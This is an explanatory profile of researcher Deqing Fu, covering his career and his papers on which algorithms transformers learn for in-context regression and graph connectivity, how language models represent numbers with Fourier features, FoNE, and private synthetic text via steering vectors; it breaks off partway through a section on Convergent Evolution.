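# Deqing Fu: career and research on transformers and multimodal models

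## Education, posts, collaborators and current role

Deqing Fu is a doctoral researcher in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. He studies the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most of his papers address one of three questions. The first is what algorithm such a network learns when it learns to solve a problem such as regression. On his website, Fu asks of transformers that learn from examples in a prompt, "does it implement gradient descent?" The second is how a network represents a number and uses that representation to add. His website summarizes this question about arithmetic in language models as "memorization vs. mechanisms?" The third is why models that accept both pictures and text often handle the two unequally, even when a picture and a passage pose the same problem.

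A *transformer* is a neural network that processes a sequence through stacked layers. Each layer combines attention, which lets one position in the sequence draw on information from others, with a small feed-forward network. A *token* is a unit of text that a model reads, such as a word, a piece of a word or a number. Meta's Llama 3 has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergent Evolution*. A token's *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

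In *in-context learning*, a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations can then translate a fourth. *Interpretability* is research into what a trained model computes internally and how. A *multimodal model* handles more than one kind of input or output, which in Fu's work means text and images.

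### Education and posts

Fu spent six years at the University of Chicago. His CV lists three bachelor's degrees for 2016 to 2020, in mathematics and computer science (both with honours) and in statistics, followed by a master's in statistics from 2020 to 2022. Only an older version of the CV mentions that he spent the summer of 2017 as a student researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago. The earliest paper on either list, published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2021, concerns image translation, the conversion of a picture from one style or domain into another. Fu was the third of its four authors.

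Fu then spent three summers, from 2021 to 2023, as a software engineering intern at Google. He worked on image search, on a team named Knowledge Engine, and on the multilingual side of Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. He began his doctorate at USC in 2022.

From May to December 2024, Fu worked with the Llama team at Meta, first as a research scientist intern and then as a student researcher. His host there, Lawrence Chen, and the three colleagues Fu names all co-authored a paper with him on a reward model that checks image descriptions token by token. That autumn he was also a visiting graduate student at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science at UC Berkeley, in a programme on generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data it was not trained on.

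In June 2025 he became a student researcher at Bluelight AI, an interpretability company. One of his three hosts, Gunnar Carlsson, co-founded the company and is an emeritus professor of mathematics at Stanford. Carlsson applies topology, the mathematics of shape, to large data sets and to the layers of language models, according to Zilliz's *Gunnar Carlsson*. In December 2025 Carlsson and another of Fu's hosts, Jakob Hansen, wrote in the company's *From the Lab* about cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen3 language models. These auxiliary networks re-express the computation in a model's layers as a smaller set of active features, which people can then try to interpret.

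Fu's CV lists the Bluelight post as ongoing, but its newest entries date from August 2025, so it confirms the post only up to about then. Later sources place him at USC. His website, whose latest news item is from October 2025, describes him as a fourth-year PhD candidate. ALLeGRo Lab, the USC group of his adviser Robin Jia, lists him as a PhD student on a page with news up to February 2026. *Convergent Evolution*, from April 2026, has Fu as first author with a USC affiliation and email address. None of these sources mentions a finished thesis, a defence or a next job. He was therefore still a USC doctoral student as of April 2026, but this may have changed, since someone who started in 2022 could well finish around the end of 2026.

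### Advisers and collaborators

Fu has two advisers, Vatsal Sharan and Robin Jia, both assistant professors of computer science at USC, and their interests are quite far apart.

Sharan is a theorist, and many of the papers he lists prove what a learning algorithm can or cannot do with limited data or memory. In 2019 he, Aaron Sidford and Gregory Valiant proved that linear regression algorithms need more data than second-order methods if their memory grows more slowly than the square of the problem's dimension. First-order methods follow the slope of the error, while second-order methods also use its curvature and usually have to store much more. A 2022 paper he co-wrote on memory in convex optimisation, with Annie Marsden as first author, won the best paper award at COLT, a conference on learning theory. Fu's paper with both advisers on in-context regression also centres on the contrast between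 first- and second-order methods. Sharan has also worked on fairness and on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

Jia's background is in natural language processing. He took his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and then spent a year as a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research. He says he aims to understand modern deep learning systems for language and make sure they are reliable. In several early papers, he looked for inputs on which apparently good systems fail. In 2017 he and Liang tested reading comprehension systems on passages they had altered to mislead the systems (adversarial examples), and won an outstanding paper award at the EMNLP conference. A year later, they and Pranav Rajpurkar expanded SQuAD, a widely used reading comprehension test, with questions that can't be answered from the accompanying passage.

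Tianyi Zhou, a PhD student in Jia's group, is the most important of Fu's other co-authors for the work on numbers. Zhou was first author of the 2024 paper on how language models add and second author of *Convergent Evolution*. He was also first author of the paper on FoNE, a method for encoding numbers, which was accepted at ICLR 2026. Mahdi Soltanolkotabi co-authored the FoNE paper, and Fu names him and Shang-Hua Teng as close collaborators.

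Fu works with a different group of collaborators on images. Ollie Liu and Willie Neiswanger of USC both co-wrote five of Fu's papers, including IsoBench, a test that presents the same problem in several formats. Another of the five, *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is about steering multimodal models and was published at ACL, the main conference in language processing.

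Fu's CV lists six master's students and undergraduates he has supervised, five of whom have co-authored papers in his main lines of work. Among them, Woody Haosheng Gan is first author of the steering paper, and Qilin Ye is first author of a 2025 study of how transformers learn to detect whether two points in a graph are connected.

### Papers outside the main lines

Four of Fu's papers fit none of the three questions neatly.

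SCENE, published at EMNLP in 2023 with Ameya Godbole and Jia, was Fu's first paper from USC. It addresses unanswerable questions, a problem Jia had worked on earlier. A system that has only seen answerable questions tends to answer everything, and unanswerable examples cost money to write. SCENE alters existing examples automatically and uses the model itself to determine which altered versions should count as negative, so training can include negative examples that nobody wrote by hand.

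Liu and Fu jointly led DeLLMa, a paper on decisions under uncertainty written with Dani Yogatama and Neiswanger. Its method takes a language model through the steps of classical decision theory. The model lists possible outcomes, estimates how likely each is and compares them in light of the user's goals. The procedure then selects the action with the highest expected utility. ICLR accepted the paper in 2025 as a spotlight, which placed it in the top 5.1% of papers, according to Fu.

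Fu was further down the author list on the other two papers, and was sixth of seven on *Resa*. In that paper, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get mathematical reasoning out of a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters with less computing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers over many attempts, does this well but takes a lot of computing. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They train the autoencoder on one middle layer while the model processes questions and final answers, with no worked steps in between. They then freeze it, insert it into the model and train a small set of added weights so that the model's predictions with the autoencoder stay close to its predictions without it. Finally, they remove the autoencoder.

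In the best case, the resulting model kept more than 97% of the reasoning performance of a counterpart trained with reinforcement learning, after about twenty minutes of training that cost about one dollar. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers produced no meaningful reasoning gain, which is decent evidence that the autoencoder contributes something. The one-dollar figure is a little misleading, because the starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and had already learned from the outputs of a much stronger reasoning model. The method brings out an ability that came from this earlier training, and the figure doesn't include what that training cost.

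EPSVec is about private data. A hospital, for example, may want to share text that resembles its patient notes without exposing any patient. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVec*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML with Fu third of nine authors, do this with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal values to change its behaviour without retraining. The procedure runs as follows:

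1. A language model writes one synthetic text for each private record, on the same topic or with the same label.
2. For each pair, the method averages the model's internal values over all tokens of the real text, does the same for the synthetic text, and subtracts the second average from the first.
3. It shortens any difference that exceeds a fixed length C, so that no single record can pull the result far.
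4. It averages the differences over all n records, adds random noise and rescales the result to length one.

The remainder is a "dataset vector", which points from the model's default writing style towards the style of the real records. Adding it to the model's internal values at every step of generation shifts new text towards the records' style.

The noise is there to provide *differential privacy*, a formal guarantee that the presence of any one record barely changes what anyone could see in the output. For two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs, a method M must satisfy

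Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a layer's vector meets this standard if the noise has a standard deviation of at least (2C/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. Twice as many records therefore need only half as much noise. Layers add up, however. By the simplest accounting, releasing vectors for L layers multiplies both ε and δ by L.

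Building the dataset vector uses the privacy budget once, after which the vector can steer any amount of text with no further privacy loss. Earlier methods that protect each generated token use more of the budget as they generate more text. Across four data sets, the synthetic text scored on average 150% higher than that of the next-best method on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text matches the distribution of real text. The advantage was clearest when there were few private records. A classifier trained on the synthetic text was nearly as accurate as one trained on real data.

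The experiments also revealed a problem with using chat-style models to generate such data. Instruction-tuned Llama models wrote film reviews that a language model judge rated above real ones and that a classifier sorted into positive and negative almost perfectly, whereas real reviews are messier. The team therefore preferred base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, and kept them on task with a few fixed synthetic examples in the prompt. Choosing those examples also uses a small part of the privacy budget.

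### Awards and activity on AI safety

The paper on in-context regression won the best paper award at the 2023 SoCalNLP Symposium, a regional meeting on language processing. Fu entered USC on a Provost's Fellowship, and in 2025 he won the Viterbi Best Research Assistant Award, which USC's engineering school gives to one person per department. In August 2025 he obtained two grants of computing time as principal investigator, worth about $5,000 and $75,000 by his own estimate. Both were for work on Fourier features, the repeating patterns in how models represent numbers. The larger grant had Jia as co-investigator and ran to August 2026.

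His public record on AI safety is short. He helped organise the USC AI Safety Club from January 2024 to January 2025, and on 24 October 2024 he gave a guest lecture on interpretability and AI safety in a USC course on generative AI in business. According to his CV, he began organising a joint reading group on machine learning and language processing in January 2025. Judging by their titles, the talks he gave in 2025, at Duke, Chicago, Stanford and elsewhere, were about algorithms in transformers and the gap between images and text. Neither his website nor his CV states a view on how dangerous advanced AI might be or what anyone should do about it, and a year of organising a student club is weak evidence of what he thinks.

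## Which algorithms transformers learn

Linear regression is a convenient test of how in-context learning works because mathematicians know many ways to solve it. The prompt lists examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, then ends with a new x whose y the transformer has to predict. Each x is a list of d numbers, and each y is a weighted sum of those numbers, with hidden weights w that change from one prompt to the next. The transformer's parameters stay fixed, so it can only work out w while the prompt passes through its layers.

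*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the version of the task that Fu later used, with d = 20 and with inputs and weights drawn from a normal distribution. Transformers trained on this task predict about as well as least squares, the best possible method for it, but researchers disagree about how they do so. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, y is the column of outputs and S = XᵀX, the least-squares answer is w = S⁻¹Xᵀy.

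### The case for gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeats the step

w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy)

where η is the step size. After one step, w is η times the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is η times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Attention computes something very similar. It compares the new position with each earlier one through a dot product, and adds up the earlier values weighted by the results.

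The most direct evidence comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023). They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally rescales the comparisons, and constructed weights that make a single layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. For further steps, each layer subtracts the current w's prediction from every y, and the next layer works on the remainder.

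A construction like this only proves that suitable weights exist, so they also trained a single layer from scratch, on problems with ten examples and ten inputs each. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a network with weights halfway between the two had the same error as either. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the trained layer got worse in the same way as gradient descent. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from both the weights and the behaviour outside the training range.

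Working in parallel, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a standard transformer can perform a step of gradient descent or ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) in a constant number of layers. The algorithm that best described their trained models depended on depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers looked more like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. They also trained small probe networks on the model's internal values and could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the estimated w from about layer 12. That order is consistent with gradient descent, but also with any other method that starts from Xᵀy.

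Von Oswald and colleagues themselves noticed that plain gradient descent doesn't fully explain deeper networks, since their networks with several layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. A variant they called GD++ described these networks well. It takes a gradient step and also multiplies every input by (I − γS), where I is the identity matrix and γ is a tuned constant. This multiplication partly corrects for the curvature of the problem. With γ and the step size tuned for each layer, GD++ aligned almost perfectly with a trained five-layer network.

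### The case for a second-order method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that full transformers improve from layer to layer much faster than gradient descent can. Fu is first author, followed by Tian-Qi Chen, Jia and Sharan, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. They compared the transformer with Iterative Newton's Method, which keeps a matrix M as its running estimate of the inverse of S and updates it by

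M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k)SM(k), with w(k) = M(k)Xᵀy

starting from a small multiple of S. To see why this is fast, take one direction in which S simply multiplies by an eigenvalue λ. There M also acts as a plain number m, and the relative error is 1 − mλ. After one update the error is 1 − (2m − m²λ)λ, which equals (1 − mλ)². Each iteration therefore squares the error.

To reach error ε, gradient descent needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps, where κ is the condition number of S (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest). Newton's method needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps.

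Suppose S has eigenvalues 1 and 100, so κ = 100. With a step size of 1/100, gradient descent solves the steep direction at once but multiplies the error in the shallow direction by 0.99 per step, so it takes 459 steps to reduce that error to 1%. The best fixed step size, 2/101, reduces this to 231 steps. Newton's method, started at M = S/10,000, also solves the steep direction at once. Its error in the shallow direction starts at 0.9999 and is squared at each iteration, so it falls below 1% after 16 iterations.

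| Steps | Error left by gradient descent | Error left by Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.903 |
| 13 | 0.878 | 0.441 |
| 16 | 0.851 | 0.0014 |
| 18 | 0.835 | 0.000000000004 |

Newton's method is behind at first. It needs most of its iterations to overcome the condition number, and once the error is well below one, extra precision takes very few more. The paper's constant for the starting point is twice as large as the one used here, and with it the error in the steep direction starts at −1, becomes 1 and stays there. Any smaller positive constant avoids this stall, so the slip in the paper's statement doesn't affect its argument.

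Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, with eight softmax attention heads per layer, on prompts of up to 40 examples. They then froze the model and trained a linear readout for each layer to make a prediction from that layer's internal values. This let them compare the twelve predictions, in order, with the steps of a known algorithm.

They measured similarity in two ways. The first is the cosine of the angle between the two methods' lists of errors along the prompt, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. For the second, they kept the examples fixed, asked the transformer for predictions on many new inputs, fitted a weight vector to those predictions, and compared it with the algorithm's.

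By the first measure, layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 were most similar to 2, 8, 14 and 20 Newton iterations respectively, an increase of three iterations per layer. After that, the transformer and Newton's method had both practically reached the least-squares answer. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The pattern was the same with one head per layer, with 24 layers and with some noise in the outputs.

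A harder version of the task used inputs with a condition number of 100, where half the eigenvalues were 100 and half were 1. The steep directions were different in every prompt, so the network couldn't learn one fixed correction. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer's result was still close to that of 21 Newton iterations.

Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence in order and keeps only a fixed-size memory of it. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time. The similarity was 0.954 for online gradient descent and 0.920 for Newton, compared with 0.806 and 0.991 for the transformer. The LSTM did better on recent examples than on early ones, and its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues suspect its limited memory is the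 reason, since a transformer's attention can go back to every example.

They proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, with internal vectors whose length grows only in proportion to d. Three layers set up the starting matrix, each iteration takes one layer, and five layers read out the prediction.

### What a matching rate can show

The transformer's convergence rate is strong evidence that these deep networks don't use plain gradient descent. Fu and colleagues cite known lower bounds which imply that gradient-based methods can't reach error ε in substantially fewer than log(1/ε) steps, so a better step size wouldn't let gradient descent match the transformer. The rate is much weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, matches the transformer's layers just as well. Fu and colleagues therefore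 claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

The similarity scores alone are weak evidence too. Every method that works ends at the same least-squares answer, so by the last layers gradient descent with enough steps also scores about 0.99. The argument therefore depends on how the middle layers progress. A retrained readout measures what can be extracted from a layer, which may differ from what the next layer uses.

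The construction in the proof also differs from the trained network. A 12-layer transformer built this way could run only four iterations of Newton's method, whereas the trained one matched about 21. The construction replaces softmax with a simpler function and lets every position attend to all the others, including later ones. The proof establishes that transformers can run Newton's method, but it does not explain how the trained model makes three iterations' worth of progress per layer.

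One response came from the gradient descent side of the debate. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, von Oswald, Sandler and colleagues proved that GD++ can reach an error of ε in order log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, the same order as Newton's method. The speed comes from the extra multiplication in GD++. Each layer multiplies the inputs by a matrix built from inputs that earlier layers have already transformed, so the highest power of S in the calculation triples with every layer. That power rises by one per step in plain gradient descent and roughly doubles in Newton's method. Vladymyrov and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of Fu's result, and Fu and colleagues cite the paper in support of it.

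Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the algorithm. GD++ has a formula that resembles gradient descent but converges at a speed like that of a second-order method, and both sides found that deep networks converge faster than plain gradient descent. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, strengthened the second-order interpretation. They trained a linear transformer to fill in missing blocks of matrices, worked out algebraically what update its layers performed, and proved that this update converges at a second-order rate. Like the theorem on GD++, this result concerns networks without softmax, so it doesn't directly identify which algorithm Fu's GPT-2 model was using.

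*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports a result that is hard to explain if transformers run either gradient descent or Newton's method. A 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems did badly when the target values came from a different distribution, even with the same kind of input matrices. Gradient descent and Newton's method don't have this problem because their estimates are linear in the targets, so if every y doubles, the estimate of w doubles. The paper concludes that transformers are probably not running a standard numerical algorithm. It seems more likely that training produces an approximation with second-order speed, tuned to the values it was trained on.

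Work from 2026 suggests that the algorithm also varies with the task. When a regression is simple enough that its exact solution reduces to a division, a small transformer can divide using layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a layer's values. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that trained networks mainly used this method, with some other mechanism improving the fit. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) shows how to compute the exact solution with masked linear attention. Gradient descent still appears in other settings. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) covers models that write out intermediate steps, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*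 (2026) covers classification.

### When training produces an algorithm and when a shortcut

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about brittleness outside the training data. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by edges, and the task is to decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. The paper examines when a transformer learns a method that works on any graph and when it learns only a rule of thumb. Qilin Ye and Fu contributed equally, and Jia and Sharan were co-authors. They released the preprint in October 2025 and presented the paper at ICML in 2026.

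Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes were almost perfect on new random graphs of the same kind. But they almost never got the whole graph right when it was made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate clusters in which every node is linked to every other node in its cluster. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings didn't help.

The general method, as in regression, relies on high powers of a matrix. The matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, 1s on the diagonal, and 0s elsewhere. An entry of A^k is positive exactly when one node can reach the other in k steps or fewer. Ye and colleagues studied a simplified "disentangled" transformer, in which each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two. Attention multiplies three copies of its input together, so a layer can triple the number of steps covered,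 from 1 to 3, then 9, then 27.

They proved that a model with L layers can be perfect on every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ. The diameter here is the largest distance between any two connected nodes, measured along the shortest path. They also proved that every L-layer model with no negative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, so the limit is exact for such models. In experiments, trained models with two and three layers were over 99% accurate up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively, and unreliable beyond them. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, so the two-layer models that failed on chains had the capacity to solve them.

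The trained transformers had learned a different method. Ye and colleagues made the natural symmetry assumption that relabelling the nodes shouldn't change the answer, and showed that each layer's weights then split into two parts. One part passes information only along edges and computes the matrix powers. The other counts each node's neighbours, ignoring which nodes they are, and predicts that two nodes are connected when both have many. This shortcut works well on typical random graphs but fails badly on graphs made of two separate clusters, where every node has many neighbours but no path links the clusters.

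Both parts grow early in training, because both help with easy pairs. That phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps in a one-layer experiment. What happens next depends on the data:

- Disconnected graphs penalise the shortcut, because it predicts paths that don't exist.
- Connected graphs with a diameter above 3ᴸ reward it. The correct answer for a distant pair is "connected", but the edge-following part can't reach that far, so only the shortcut can reduce the error.

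If enough of the training graphs are too wide for the model, it comes to rely on the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues left those graphs out, the edge-following part came to hold almost all of the weight in the one-layer model. The same change let an ordinary two-layer transformer generalise to the two chains, and helped it on the two clusters.

Training data that is too easy also hurts performance. When a one-layer model, which has a limit of 3, was trained on graphs with diameters of at most 2, it failed on longer paths that it should have been able to handle. Graphs at the limit were the most useful, and a small share beyond it did little harm.

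The proofs assume non-negative weights, symmetry and a simplified training loss, and the networks and graphs are tiny. But the predictions still held in experiments that did not enforce non-negative weights, which makes the explanation fairly convincing for this task. The remedy would be difficult to apply to language because it requires knowing how far a model can reach and how hard each training example is, and ordinary text has no obvious counterpart to a graph's diameter.

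### A preference for low sensitivity

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (ICLR 2025), looked for a more general preference in what transformers learn. Sensitivity means how much a model's output changes when a single token or image patch is randomly altered. Across image and language tasks, transformers were less sensitive than the other architectures tested, including LSTMs and convolutional networks. Less sensitive models were also more robust to corrupted inputs, and training a transformer to be even less sensitive made it more robust. Sensitivity also tracked progress in "grokking", where a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise.

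A preference for low sensitivity helps when small changes to the input shouldn't matter. In graph connectivity they sometimes do, since removing one edge can cut a graph in two while hardly changing how many neighbours any node has. The preference might therefore make transformers more likely to learn the neighbour-counting shortcut, although Ye and colleagues explain the shortcut through the training data alone.

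## How language models represent numbers and add

A language model that answers 132 when asked for 47 + 85 may have memorized the sum from its training text, or it may compute it. We can't tell which from the answer alone, since a large model can store many sums. Fu and his co-authors therefore examined the models' internal values. They found that models represent numbers partly through *Fourier features*, components that repeat with a fixed period, such as every 10 integers. These let a model add without carrying digits.

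### Numbers as angles

A component with period 10 places each number on a circle by its last digit, like a clock face with ten positions 36 degrees apart. To add 47 and 85, the model can add their angles, 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and 5 × 36 = 180 degrees. The sum is 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position for 2, the last digit of 132. The tens digits don't affect this result, and the carry only adds a full turn, which leaves the position unchanged.

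Long periods give the approximate size of the answer. On a circle with period 520, the angles for 47 and 85 add up to about 91.4 degrees, the position for 132. But neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 0.7 degrees apart, so a small error in the angle shifts the answer by several units. If the long period narrows the answer to between 128 and 136, a last digit of 2 identifies it as 132.

A model gives every possible answer n a score. In the simplest version of this scheme, each circle adds a wave cos(2π(n − 132)/T) to the scores, where T is the period. With four waves of equal weight, the scores are:

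| Candidate | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 131 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −1 | 1.118 |
| 137 | 0.998 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.002 |
| 142 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.993 |
| 232 | 0.355 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.355 |

An answer that is off by ten scores almost as high as the right answer, while one that is off by one scores far lower. When a model that adds this way makes a mistake, its answer should therefore tend to be off by a multiple of ten.

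### What each part of the model contributes

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for this scheme in a real language model. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, with Fu as second author, followed by his two advisers. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on addition questions in five different wordings. Neither number exceeded 260, because GPT-2 XL has single tokens only for numbers up to 520. The model correctly answered 99.74% of the held-out examples, which made up a tenth of the total.

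They first converted each layer's internal values into a prediction, as though that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was seldom exact but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers corrected it. This step-by-step correction looks more like calculation than recall. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which a single feed-forward layer converted a country's name into its capital's.

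They then converted the output of each attention and feed-forward layer into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, the feed-forward layer at depth 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the attention layer at depth 40 had its strongest components at periods 5 and 10. Across the test set, both kinds of layer had unusually strong components with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the feed-forward layers had strong components with long periods.

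To test whether the model needs these components, Zhou and colleagues removed them. A filter replaced each layer's output with the closest possible vector that had no components in a chosen band. The dividing line was a period of about 10, and accuracy changed as follows:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
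| Feed-forward only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without long periods in the feed-forward layers, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short periods in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly work out its remainders. The evidence strongly supports the first claim, but the second needs some qualification. Filtering short periods from the attention layers alone leaves accuracy at 78%, but filtering them from the feed-forward layers too lowers it to 27%, so the feed-forward layers evidently do much of the work on the last digit when attention can't. The filters also remove all short periods together, so the results show that the model needs short periods as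 a group but don't isolate the effects of periods 2, 5 and 10.

The same network trained on addition from random initial weights reached 94.44% accuracy. It had no strong short-period components and was often off by one, as expected of a model that can only estimate the sum roughly. Pre-training on ordinary text therefore seemed to help with addition, probably through the number embeddings. The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen embeddings from the pre-trained version and randomly initialized its other weights, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

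That is good evidence that pre-trained embeddings help, but weaker evidence that their Fourier features are the reason, because the transplant also copies everything else in the embeddings, including how they group numbers by size.

As expected, most wrong answers from larger models were off by a multiple of 10, whether the models were prompted with examples or simply asked. The share was 93% for GPT-J, 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM 2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

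### Trigonometry or digits

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark's 2025 paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describes the arithmetic as trigonometry. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues cite it alongside the 2024 paper as evidence of periodic features in the machinery that performs addition. The two accounts are closely related, since adding angles on a circle is trigonometry.

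Amit Arnold Levy and Mor Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* is compatible with the idea that models represent numbers on circles, though it sounds more like a rival account. A number's position on a circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on a circle with period 100 gives its last two. A model that stores digits on circles therefore fits both descriptions, so the disagreement must be about how the model gets from the digits of the inputs to those of the answer. Error patterns don't help much to settle this, because forgetting a carry in column-by-column addition also gives an answer that is off by a multiple of ten.

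### Writing the features into the embedding

If models learn Fourier features anyway, a designer could supply exact ones from the start. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this by replacing every number in a text with one special token and adding a computed code to its embedding. For each digit, the code has two entries, the cosine and sine of 2πx/T, which give a point on a circle. The period T runs through powers of ten. For 4.17, the periods are 0.1, 1 and 10, and the points give the remainders after division by each period, which are 0.07, 0.17 and 4.17. On the period-10 circle alone, 4.17 and 4.18 would be nearly the same point. To produce an answer, the method compares two output entries per digit with ten positions on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the best match.

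A seemingly simpler method encodes the digits directly, with 567 as [5, 6, 7], but transformers rescale their internal values, which makes 888888 and 999999 nearly the same. On six-digit decimal addition, this direct code peaked at 99.3% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE exceeded that after six. When the period was 5 instead of 10, accuracy on the same task fell to 1.52%, because 2 and 7 share the same point on a circle of period 5.

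FoNE's biggest advantage is that it needs less training data. On six-digit addition with three digits after the decimal point, a small transformer using FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples. Models that split numbers into digits or pieces needed 64 times as many, or 409,600. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Zhou and colleagues report that a model with 38 million parameters outperformed a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion. FoNE was also the only method with 100% accuracy on over 100,000 test examples across addition, subtraction and multiplication, though the multiplication result was for three-digit numbers. In their 2025 preprint, FoNE reached 98.56% accuracy on a harder multiplication set, compared with 81.21% for separate digits.

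Multiplication is where the method has met its main objection. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, accept that Fourier codes suit addition. If a number x has the code e^(2πix/T), then

e^(2πi(x+y)/T) = e^(2πix/T) · e^(2πiy/T)

so the network can treat each period separately. No such shortcut exists for products, they argue. With limited numerical precision, each part of the product's code depends on many parts of both inputs' codes. The network in effect has to recover the digits, multiply them with each other, carry, and convert the result back.

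Taking logarithms first makes multiplication easy but addition hard. Kreitner and colleagues tried to build a system that switches between the two codes, but couldn't get it to work. Their alternative, BitTokens, represents a decimal number with the 64 bits computers normally use to store it, plus the bits of its reciprocal to help with division. They trained small models on several numerical tasks and ordinary text together, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, while those using BitTokens were nearly perfect on all three.

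The objection is convincing for long numbers, but its proof that decoding is unavoidable examines only two routes to the product. Both include a decoding step, but a third might not. Even if decoding is necessary, a network may be able to do the extra computation when numbers are short, which is consistent with FoNE's perfect score on three-digit multiplication. Ordinary digit tokens also did better than any single-token code, including BitTokens, at averaging a list of numbers, probably because a model that writes its answer digit by digit has several steps to compute it.

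### Spikes without usable structure

FoNE builds in Fourier features deliberately, but ordinary language models have them without anyone designing them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines where these features come from and whether they are useful. Fu, Zhou and the two advisers wrote it with Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego.

The usual way to find the features is to take the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to N − 1 and compute, for each frequency ν,

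F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · e^(−2πiνn)

A spike in the size of F at ν = 1/10 means something in the embeddings repeats every ten numbers. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained system they examined. These included transformers, non-transformer models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign each word a fixed list of numbers. The spikes appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than nearby numbers.

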